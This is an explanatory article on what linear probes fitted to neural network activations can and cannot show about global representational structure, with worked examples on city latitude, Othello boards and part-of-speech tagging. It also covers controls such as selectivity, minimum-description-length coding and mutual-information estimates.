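# What linear probes can and cannot show about the global structure of neural network representations

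## What is a linear probe, and what counts as global structure?

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to predict some property of the network's input. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the contents of a square on a game board, or the latitude of a city. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Researchers have often drawn the larger conclusion that the network has an internal map, timeline or board. Whether that follows depends on what it means to say that a network "represents" latitude, which can mean at least four things.

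### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream.

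The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, along with the weight matrices that interact with it, leaves the model's behavior exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to represent latitude. Probes therefore work with directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates. The residual stream has between 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates in Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023.

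### Fitting and scoring a probe

Take n cities with known latitudes. The experimenter runs each name through the network, saves the activation at one layer on the last token of the name, and stacks these vectors into a matrix A with n rows and d columns. The latitudes form a column Y. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fit their probes by ridge regression, which picks the weights W that minimize

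‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error. The other term penalizes large weights, and the number λ sets how heavily. The minimum has a closed form,

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix, and the predicted latitude of a city with activation h is the dot product of h and Ŵ. (Subtracting the column means beforehand removes the need for an intercept.) The penalty is there because d is large. With more coordinates than cities, AᵀA has no inverse, and a linear map can usually fit the training latitudes perfectly even after someone has shuffled them at random. Any λ above zero gives a unique solution. Gurnee and Tegmark choose its value by cross-validation within the training set.

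A good fit to the training cities therefore means little, and what counts is the score on held-out test cities. For a numerical target the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose the test set holds only Oslo (59.9° north), Cairo (30.0° north) and Nairobi (1.3° south), and a probe predicts 55, 33 and 4 degrees north. The squared errors add up to about 61, compared with 1,873 for predicting the mean latitude every time, so R² is about 0.97. Yet the errors range from roughly 330 to 590 kilometres. When the target spans the globe, a probe can have a high R² by getting little more than the region right. When the target is a category, such as the contents of a board square, the probe computes one weighted sum per category. The score is then accuracy, the share of test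 items for which the correct category has the highest sum.

The latitude prediction depends only on the component of h along Ŵ. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the components of h along the other 8,191 perpendicular directions could take any values without changing the probe's score.

### From a diagnostic of layers to evidence for world models

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur together) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a widely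 used image classifier, the probes' error in predicting an image's class falls almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed. The error falls because the information about the image becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract. Later layers cannot contain more of that information than earlier ones, since they receive nothing else. Alain and Bengio also used probes for debugging, and found that in a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half, the skipped half carried no useful signal.

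In these experiments, the probe and the network had the same target. An image classifier ends in a linear classifier, so training pushes its last layer toward linear separability. Other researchers probed for targets that appear nowhere in the training objective, where success is more surprising. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used a small GPT-style model whose only task was to continue transcripts of Othello games with legal moves. The researchers treated the board as the model's "world", recovered the board's contents from the activations, and took this as evidence for an emergent world model.

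Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones in that study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then traced the linear probes' poorer results to the labels. Linear probes reached 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black discs from white ones, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, but 99% at telling "my disc" from "your disc". A linear probe may therefore fail only because the experimenter chose the wrong variable. Gurnee and Tegmark extended the approach from game boards to real geography by extracting a map of the world from Llama-2.

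### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, usually stated as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak reading, on which some or many features work this way, from a strong reading, on which all or nearly all do. Smith considers the weak reading well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong reading, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also object that no finding could refute the weak reading, because any feature that fails the test can be counted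 as an exception. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, instead divide the hypothesis into the claim that features are linearly embedded in the activations and the claim that a linear decoder can recover them, and a probe tests only the second.

### Four claims about latitude

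Suppose a researcher reports that a language model represents the latitude of cities. The weakest form of this claim is that latitude is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe trained on some cities predicts the latitudes of others. A high R² on a random test split is enough to show this. In such a split, almost every test city is in the same country as some of the training cities.

A stronger claim is that one direction carries latitude across all groups, so that the same weights work in Norway and in Kenya, and for lakes as well as cities. The random split cannot establish this. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a successful latitude probe might combine two unrelated directions, one for the latitudes of cities and another for those of natural landmarks. Better evidence would come from testing whether the probe transfers to groups it wasn't trained on. In a held-out-group test,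 the probe is trained without any Norwegian cities and then has to predict Oslo's latitude. In a cross-condition test, it is trained on cities and then has to predict the latitudes of lakes. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes shared directions necessary, because attention and the final output step extract information through linear maps. They prove that any feature that passes through such a map must lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context. But their definition of such a feature already requires that one fixed linear readout recover it in every context, and whether latitude meets that requirement has to be tested empirically.

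Latitude might also organize the geometry of the representation, meaning the distances and angles among the activation vectors. If so, cities at similar latitudes have similar activations, other things being equal, and the north–south axis accounts for a good part of the variation among cities. A probe's score is little evidence of this, since it ignores everything perpendicular to one direction. One can test it by comparing distances between activations with distances in latitude, or by regressing the activations on latitude to measure how much of their variance it predicts, a quantity called reverse predictivity. A probe could decode latitude perfectly from a direction with almost no variance, in which case latitude might have little effect on the geometry. A network could also arrange cities from south to north along a coiled curve, from which a linear probe could not decode latitude well.

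Finally, "represents" may mean that the network uses latitude in computing its outputs. Decoding cannot show this, because the information may sit in a part of the activation that later layers do not use. To test for use, researchers can intervene by shifting the activation for Oslo southward along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers about Oslo's climate or neighbours change accordingly. A network can also use information that a linear probe misses. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

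### Local information and global structure

Local information describes one item or a small set of items without specifying how they relate to the rest. An example is the fact that Bergen and Oslo are in the same country. A network may store such facts as group-membership features, which are directions that mark only which group an item belongs to. One direction might mark Norway and another Kenya. The network may also have conjunctive features, which are active only for a particular combination of properties, such as "northern and a lake" or "true and about cities".

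Global structure is an arrangement that holds across all groups and conditions, so that one rule relates any two items. Latitude is an example. Subtracting one place's latitude from another's gives how much farther north the second place is, and this works the same way for Oslo and Bergen, Oslo and Nairobi, or Nairobi and Lake Victoria. Country labels support no such rule, because the labels "in Norway" and "in Kenya" don't indicate which country is farther north.

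Training a probe can supply an ordering that the network's country features lack. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a network with a nearly independent direction for each country. A probe can weight each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results, which places every city at the centre of its country. R² could still be high because most countries cover only a small part of the range from pole to pole, but the ordering of countries from south to north would exist only in the probe's weights. Gurnee and Tegmark also note that a network might have a hierarchy of membership features, including features for regions larger or smaller than countries. A probe could then use a regional feature to place a country absent from its training data.

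### When does decodable structure count as a world model?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that grew out of the probing literature. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that computes the activation. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple function g for which

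g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ is a simple function that maps the world to a reduced image of it, M. In words, passing the world through the network and then applying g gives the same result as simplifying the world directly. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the living room, α is the camera, and φ returns the robot's position on a floor plan. For cities, φ looks up the latitude, α covers everything that leads people to write about the place, and g is the probe. Both functions must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, for instance linear maps in the case of g, since otherwise every network would qualify. The equation may hold approximately.

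Li and colleagues look inside the network rather than at its performance, because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything they would call a model of the game. They also add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function recovers M directly from the input, and "emergent" if none recovers it from the output. It is "causal" if the value of M also determines some aspect of what the network does. They give the example of a single neuron in a model trained on Amazon reviews, whose activation tracked the sentiment of the text. The model wrote negative continuations when the experimenters fixed the neuron's activation at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

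If g must be linear, the core of this definition is an accurate linear probe. Once the conditions on input and output hold, linear decodability is nearly enough for a learned and emergent world model. Causal use is a further grade. Li and colleagues set this threshold low by design and describe their criteria as relatively weak. For example, a sum of country labels would satisfy the equation with an error no larger than the size of a country. Li and colleagues also warn that in high dimensions some linear map is likely to pick out a simple aspect of the world that the network never uses.

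Other researchers use the term more strictly. Gurnee and Tegmark call the spatial representations they found ingredients of a world model, but say these do not amount to a dynamic causal world model. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, reserve the name "linear world model" for networks in which the decoded variables account for most of the variance in the activations. They do so because the structure that a probe ignores can affect how well a network performs in conditions outside its training data.

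## What does a successful linear readout prove?

Many different arrangements of the activations can produce a high probe score on held-out cities. Simple algebra shows which arrangements produce the same score, and why a low score is also ambiguous.

### Linear maps change distances but not scores

Let A again be the matrix of activations, and let M be any invertible d × d matrix. Multiplying by M gives new activations AM, a stretched, squashed or sheared copy of the old ones. If a probe with weights W predicts AW on the old activations, then a probe with weights M⁻¹W predicts

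AM · M⁻¹W = AW

on the new ones. Every prediction is the same as before, for training and test cities alike. An unregularized probe can therefore do exactly as well on the new activations as on the old.

A successful linear probe does not show which activations are closest to each other. Suppose three cities have the activations (0,0), (1,0) and (0,10), so that the nearest neighbour of the first city is the second, at distance 1. If we stretch the first axis by 100, the second city moves to (100,0), and the nearest neighbour of the first city becomes the third, still at distance 10. A probe for the first coordinate still returns 0, 1 and 0 if we reduce its weight from 1 to 0.01, and a probe for the second coordinate needs no change.

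The next layer of a network can compensate in the same way, by multiplying its own weights by M⁻¹, so distances between activations can change without changing the network's output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that these distances are still meaningful. Gradient descent depends on scale, since it learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance. Networks trained from different random starting weights also develop similar high-variance directions, and so have similar distances between examples. However, Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, conclude that a claim based on probing should hold under any invertible linear change of coordinates (plus a shift, if the output step has a bias). They prove that such a map connects the final hidden states of any two models that give identical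 output scores for every input. The proof assumes that the hidden states span the whole space and that the output matrix has full rank.

Invertible linear maps keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, but they can change distances. If one direction encodes latitude in both Norway and Kenya, some direction still does so after any such map. But the claim that cities at similar latitudes have similar activations can be true before the map and false after it. An unregularized linear probe fits equally well in both cases, so its success provides no evidence for a claim about distances.

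Ridge regression weakens the invariance. On the new activations it minimizes ‖Y − AMW‖² + λ‖W‖², and substituting V = MW turns this into

‖Y − AV‖² + λ‖M⁻¹V‖²

This is the original regression with a different penalty, one that penalizes the use of stretched directions less and shrunken directions more. If the squared, centred activations along a principal direction add up to s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares fit along it. With λ = 1 and s = 1, the fraction is one half. Stretching the direction by a factor of 100 raises s to 10,000 and the fraction to 0.9999. Rotations leave the penalty unchanged because they preserve the length of V. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) point out in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that rotating or shifting the activations does not affect the accuracy of a decoder that has an intercept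 and a squared penalty on its weights.

A good ridge score is weak evidence that the target does not lie only in very low-variance directions. It is weak because the experimenter usually tunes λ, and shrinking all the activations tenfold and λ a hundredfold gives identical predictions.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

A linear probe can fit even shuffled latitudes perfectly if the activation vectors of the training cities are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as cities. Kornblith and colleagues prove more broadly that any similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear transformations assigns the same value to every set of n linearly independent activation vectors, whether they are arranged like a map or scattered at random.

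In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many two-class labelings of n points in d dimensions are linearly separable as n grows beyond d. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation. The points must be in general position, which means that every subset of d or fewer is linearly independent. Let C(n, d) be the number of the 2ⁿ possible labelings that some hyperplane through the origin separates.

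Now add one more point. If a hyperplane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling yields two new ones. If no such hyperplane exists, the old labeling fixes the new point's side and yields only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so exactly C(n, d−1) of the old labelings yield two. Hence

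C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

and repeating this step down to a single point gives

C(n, d) = 2 × [ binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, d−1) ]

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the fraction of labelings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. For n ≤ d the probability is 1, since there are too few tosses to produce d heads. For n = 2d it is exactly one half, because 2d−1 tosses give either fewer than d heads or fewer than d tails, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

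With d = 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce every labeling of up to 4,096 items. By Orhan's normal approximation to the formula, it can reproduce about 98% of the labelings of 8,000 items. The share is half at 8,192 items and about 1% at 8,400. As d grows, the share drops more sharply relative to n, and the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the limit as a step function. An intercept counts as one more dimension. Numerical targets have no such threshold. If the targets are random numbers, a least-squares fit with an intercept explains on average d/(n−1) of their variance in the training set, which is again about half when n = 2d.

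Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and that fewer labelings are then separable. In the paper's extension of Cover's theory, the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component of the data spans. If all the activations lay in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 dimensions, the capacity would be 100 items instead of 8,192, and a perfect fit to 5,000 arbitrary labels would be very unlikely. Cover's count is therefore an upper limit on what a probe can memorize.

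Testing a probe on held-out items removes the problem of memorization. If the labels are random coin tosses, the training labels carry no information about the test labels, so expected test accuracy is 50% however well the probe fits the training set.

A probe can succeed on held-out examples just by identifying which group they belong to. Suppose each city's activation contained only a direction for its country, and the 200 country directions were linearly independent. A probe could then fit any value for each country, not just its latitude. Even if an experimenter assigned each country a random number, the probe would predict that number for held-out cities, as long as the training set contained other cities from the same country. Testing the probe on countries excluded from training would expose this problem, but adding more cities would not, because for this purpose the sample consists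 of 200 countries.

### Random features

Even a network that has learned nothing can support a successful probe. Let x be an input such as an image, and let each of d features be a wave with a random frequency wⱼ and a random phase bⱼ:

fⱼ(x) = √(2/d) · cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

As d grows, the dot product f(x)·f(x′) approaches a fixed function k(x, x′), called a kernel. If the frequencies come from a normal distribution, the kernel is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Now choose training inputs x₁ to xₙ and numbers α₁ to αₙ, and give the probe the weights W = Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ). Its prediction for a new input is

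W·f(x) = Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ)·f(x) ≈ Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

which is a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs, with heights that the probe can adjust. Enough bumps can approximate almost any smooth function of x. The probe is linear in the features, but together with the random map it works like a flexible nonlinear method applied to the raw input.

Kutluozen and colleagues state the result formally, building on earlier work by Rahimi and Recht. If the kernel can express the target function, then for any error tolerance, a sufficiently wide random map almost certainly has a linear readout within that tolerance. The theorem does not specify the required width, so they ran a simulation. They drew two variables uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random waves, and fed the result to an untrained two-layer network. By a width of about 100, linear probes on the network recovered both variables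 with R² close to 1. Language models and many vision models are far wider than that. In the vision encoders they tested, however, pretraining did add structure beyond that of a random kernel.

A linear probe can sometimes recover a property from a random map of the input, which weakens the evidence from probing. This objection is much stronger against probes for simple visual properties than against probes for facts about the world. The position of an object in a picture is a fairly smooth function of the pixels, so a probe can still recover it after a random map. The latitude of a city is not a smooth function of its name. A probe on a wide random map of names could memorize the training cities, but nothing in the name "Oslo" would place it near Bergen. If a probe predicts the latitudes of cities it wasn't trained on, it must be using something other than memorization, such as information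 from the model's training or regional patterns of spelling.

### One readout and the whole family of readouts

Lee and Kondor define the probe-invisible subspace as the directions that no probe in a given set responds to. Adding a longitude probe to a latitude probe shrinks this subspace by only one dimension. Lee and Kondor prove that if the same set of properties can be read out linearly from two models, the parts of their activations outside this subspace are the same up to a change of coordinates. The parts inside it can differ in any way.

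Using every possible target at once gives a very different result. Let X hold the centred activations of n items, and let z be a target with one value per item. The predictions of ridge regression on these items are

ẑ = Kz, where K = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix K depends on the activations and the penalty but not on the target. For 1,000 cities it has 500,500 independent entries, and one latitude probe supplies only the 1,000 numbers in Kz. Predictions for n linearly independent targets determine K completely. If λ is known and above zero, one can then solve for XXᵀ, the table of dot products between all pairs of activations, and the distances follow from

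‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ

The full family of ridge readouts determines the representation's geometry up to rotation, reflection and shift. Without a penalty, the readouts show only which targets can be decoded perfectly. When there are as many dimensions as items, every target usually can be, so the distances between items remain unknown.

Harvey and colleagues use matrices like K to connect decoding with popular measures of similarity between networks. They give each item an independent random target value, fit the best readout in each of two networks, and average the agreement between the two readouts over all such targets. If the fit penalizes only the size of the weights, this average, suitably normalized, is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. If it penalizes only the size of the readout's output, the result is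 a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which does not change under invertible linear maps. The ridge penalty combines the two, and the average squared difference between the readouts is then a distance called GULP.

We can infer little about any particular variable from these averages. Almost all of the random targets are meaningless, like a random number assigned to each city, and latitude is only one direction among n−1. Two networks could therefore have a high CKA score but different readouts of latitude, or similar readouts of latitude and almost nothing else in common.

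Harvey and colleagues also compare decoding with the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two sets of activations after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. Let P be this distance after rescaling both sets so that the trace of each K is 1, in which case P² ranges from 0 to 2. Let D be the average squared difference between the readouts, and let R be the participation ratio of the difference between the two K matrices, which measures roughly how many dimensions that difference is spread over. Then

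P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

If P is small, D must be small too, so similar geometry guarantees similar readouts on average. The reverse holds only when R is low. For P² = 1 and R = 2, D lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With the same P but R = 100, D lies between 0.01 and 0.03. Two networks can therefore have clearly different geometries and still nearly agree on the average readout, because the difference is spread over many dimensions. Exact agreement on every target would rule this out, but an experiment with a handful of probes tests far too few targets to show that.

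### Why a linear probe can fail

A linear probe can fail even when the representation contains the information. Suppose a network stores two properties as coordinates that are each +1 or −1, and the probe must predict whether they match. The matching cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the non-matching cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe cannot classify all four cases correctly, even though the product of the coordinates gives the answer.

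A more flexible probe could compute the product, but it should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A probe limited to a few neurons fails this requirement, since a rotation can spread the same information over all the neurons. Lee and Kondor look for families of continuous functions in which applying any invertible linear map or shift to a member's input gives another member of the family. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which is their definition of a shallow probe. Apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only families that qualify are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with an intercept are the degree 1 case. The definition excludes small neural networks, because adding two networks of a given size generally produces a larger one. A researcher who accepts another notion of simplicity can therefore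 reject the classification.

Even at degree 2, a full probe on 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients, so its success on the training set proves less than a linear probe's. Lee and Kondor instead use products of two linear readouts, which need only about twice as many coefficients as a linear probe. They tested these on Pythia, a family of open language models, with a task about agreement between tokens. They scored the probes by AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). The products beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points, so the linear probes had missed much of what the activations contained.

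A linear probe can also fail when the network stores every feature as a direction. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation as y = Wz, where z lists the values of all the features and W has one column per feature. With three features in a plane, a linear readout of only the first would have to be perpendicular to the columns of the other two, which is impossible unless those two columns lie along the same line. Otherwise, any linear readout of the first feature picks up interference from at least one of the others. If only a few features are active at a time, a nonlinear method can still recover them by searching for the smallest set of active features that reproduces the activation.

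Garg and colleagues calculate how many more dimensions a representation needs when its features must be linearly readable. Suppose there are m features, at most k are active at once, and no readout may be off by more than ε. In the worst case, the interference from all the active features adds up, so each can contribute at most about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by up to roughly √(log m / d), and keeping this below ε/k requires d to grow like k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of directions does much better. With nonlinear recovery, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

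For a million features (m) with 100 active at once (k), Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. These figures assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1, so they are only rough guides. The figure of 20,000 is also an extrapolation, because Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for errors above k^(3/2)·√5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. Since the features range from −1 to 1, a probe that always returned zero would have a smaller error.

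The quadratic requirement also applies only if the readout must work for every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that for any given combination, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. Interference terms with random signs mostly cancel, so k of them add up to about √k times the size of one. Under superposition, probes may therefore be accurate on most inputs but wrong on particular combinations of features.

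Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic data, using 50 to 10,000 features. The target was whether the first feature exceeded 0.5, and the training set left out certain combinations of active features. For example, feature 1 might appear with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3. With up to 500 features, a linear probe on the activations reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the held-out combinations. Sparse coding, which learns the columns of W from the data and then searches for the active features, reached 0.92. The same search reached about 0.97 for every number of features when it was given the true columns, which shows that the activations still contained the information. The researchers trained the same kind of linear classifier on the recovered features as on the raw activations, so the difference came from the form of the input. Above 500 features, sparse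 coding learned the columns poorly and was less accurate than the linear probe.

Sparse coding had only a tiny advantage on real language models. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it averaged 95.79% across eight text-classification datasets, while a linear probe averaged 95.62%. These tests did not hold out combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark for natural language does so. It is therefore still unknown how often superposition causes linear probes to fail in real language models.

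## Is the structure in the network, or in the probe, the input or the architecture?

A probe may predict the latitudes of held-out cities well because of what the network learned in training. Its score may also come from what the probe learned from its own labels, from information already explicit in the input, or from an architecture that preserves the input well even with random weights. Researchers have developed controls for each of these explanations. Most of the original experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small language models that are now obsolete, so their accuracies are of historical interest, but recent papers still use the controls.

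### Random labels for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing words. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the activation for one word in a sentence and predicts which of 45 tags the word has, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can score well by identifying the word and outputting the tag it had in the training set.

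A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" gets the tag "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences is labeled an adverb. Since no network could have learned these tags from text, the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

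Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe on its first contextual layer reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was thus only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags, but much better at memorizing the random ones. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, a popular regularization method that switches off random units during training, did not improve selectivity.

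Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, so probes there rely more on word identity. They therefore argue that a probe's results depend on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation.

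The ELMo comparison also shows that control accuracy depends partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads out properties by prompting the language model. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity therefore ranked it as the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. For this reason, the paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

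Control tasks have a more basic limitation for maps. When every test city is new to the probe, the expected control score is at chance, so selectivity is the ordinary score minus the chance score. High selectivity rules out the memorization of individual cities, but testing on held-out cities already does that.

### Counting the bits a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after learning at very different speeds. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. This is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is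 confident and wrong.

Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so they have to build one as they go. In the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, compress the following block, and continue to the end. If the blocks end at items t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

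L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ items and i runs from 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, which ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data.

Suppose that 1,000 items each have one of four labels, and that the labels are sent in blocks ending at items 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take two bits each, or 200 bits. If the probe trained on them already gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 337 bits. A second probe might still be at chance after 100 items, give the correct label a probability of one half after 200, and reach 0.9 only after 500. Its total would be 200 + 200 + 300 + 76 = 776 bits. The two probes do equally well on the last block, but the second code is more than twice as long.

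Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's embedding layer, which has no information about context, the probe was less accurate on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%). This makes sense because a real tag can depend on the rest of the sentence, while a random tag depends only on the word. But the code for the real tags was shorter, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. The probe had to learn the random tags word by word, but it could learn the regularities in the real tags from a few examples. Of the ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

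They also computed a variational code, whose length directly includes the information in the probe's weights. Training with this code removes units the probe doesn't need. The results were similar. On the embedding layer, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137.

A short code shows that a regularity is easy to learn, but country labels are also easy to learn. Suppose an experimenter encodes the latitude bands of 40,000 places in random order. A probe that adds up country features needs only a few places from each country before it can predict the rest. A probe that uses a single latitude direction might succeed with examples from fewer countries, but this would shorten the code mostly in the first few blocks and barely change its total length. If the experimenter instead sent one country at a time, a probe that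 relied on country labels would need many extra bits for each new country, and the code would become a series of held-out-group tests.

### Does an activation contain more than its input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the attempt to separate the probe's contribution from the network's. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and an activation R:

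I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a property T and an activation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before the activation is known and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's prediction error, measured in bits, is never less than the remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex, and there is no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task.

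Their main theorem is more damaging to probing in general. Processing data cannot add information about T. If every sentence also produces different activations, as is almost certain with continuous vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as its input text, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but nothing about BERT.

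Pimentel and colleagues also criticize control tasks. The optimal solution to one is a lookup table with no learned parameters at all. Such tasks also remove the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. And a preference for high selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. As an alternative they propose control functions, which strip out some of the information in an activation. The gain is the information lost:

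G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their experiments, c replaced each contextual activation with a fixed vector for the word, so the gain measured what context adds. For part-of-speech tags, multilingual BERT had a positive gain over fastText, a set of static word embeddings, in only five of eleven languages. The largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, BERT had a positive gain in all eleven languages, but it was at most 12%.

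Some of the estimated gains for part-of-speech tags were negative, including −4.2% in Turkish. With true mutual information, the gain could not be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. So in practice even their estimates depend on how easily a probe can extract the information. They accept that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and say that researchers should define ease of extraction more rigorously. Voita and Titov's code length is one such definition. Mutual information limits how far a code can compress the labels, but a representation gets close to that limit only if a probe can easily learn how the labels relate to it.

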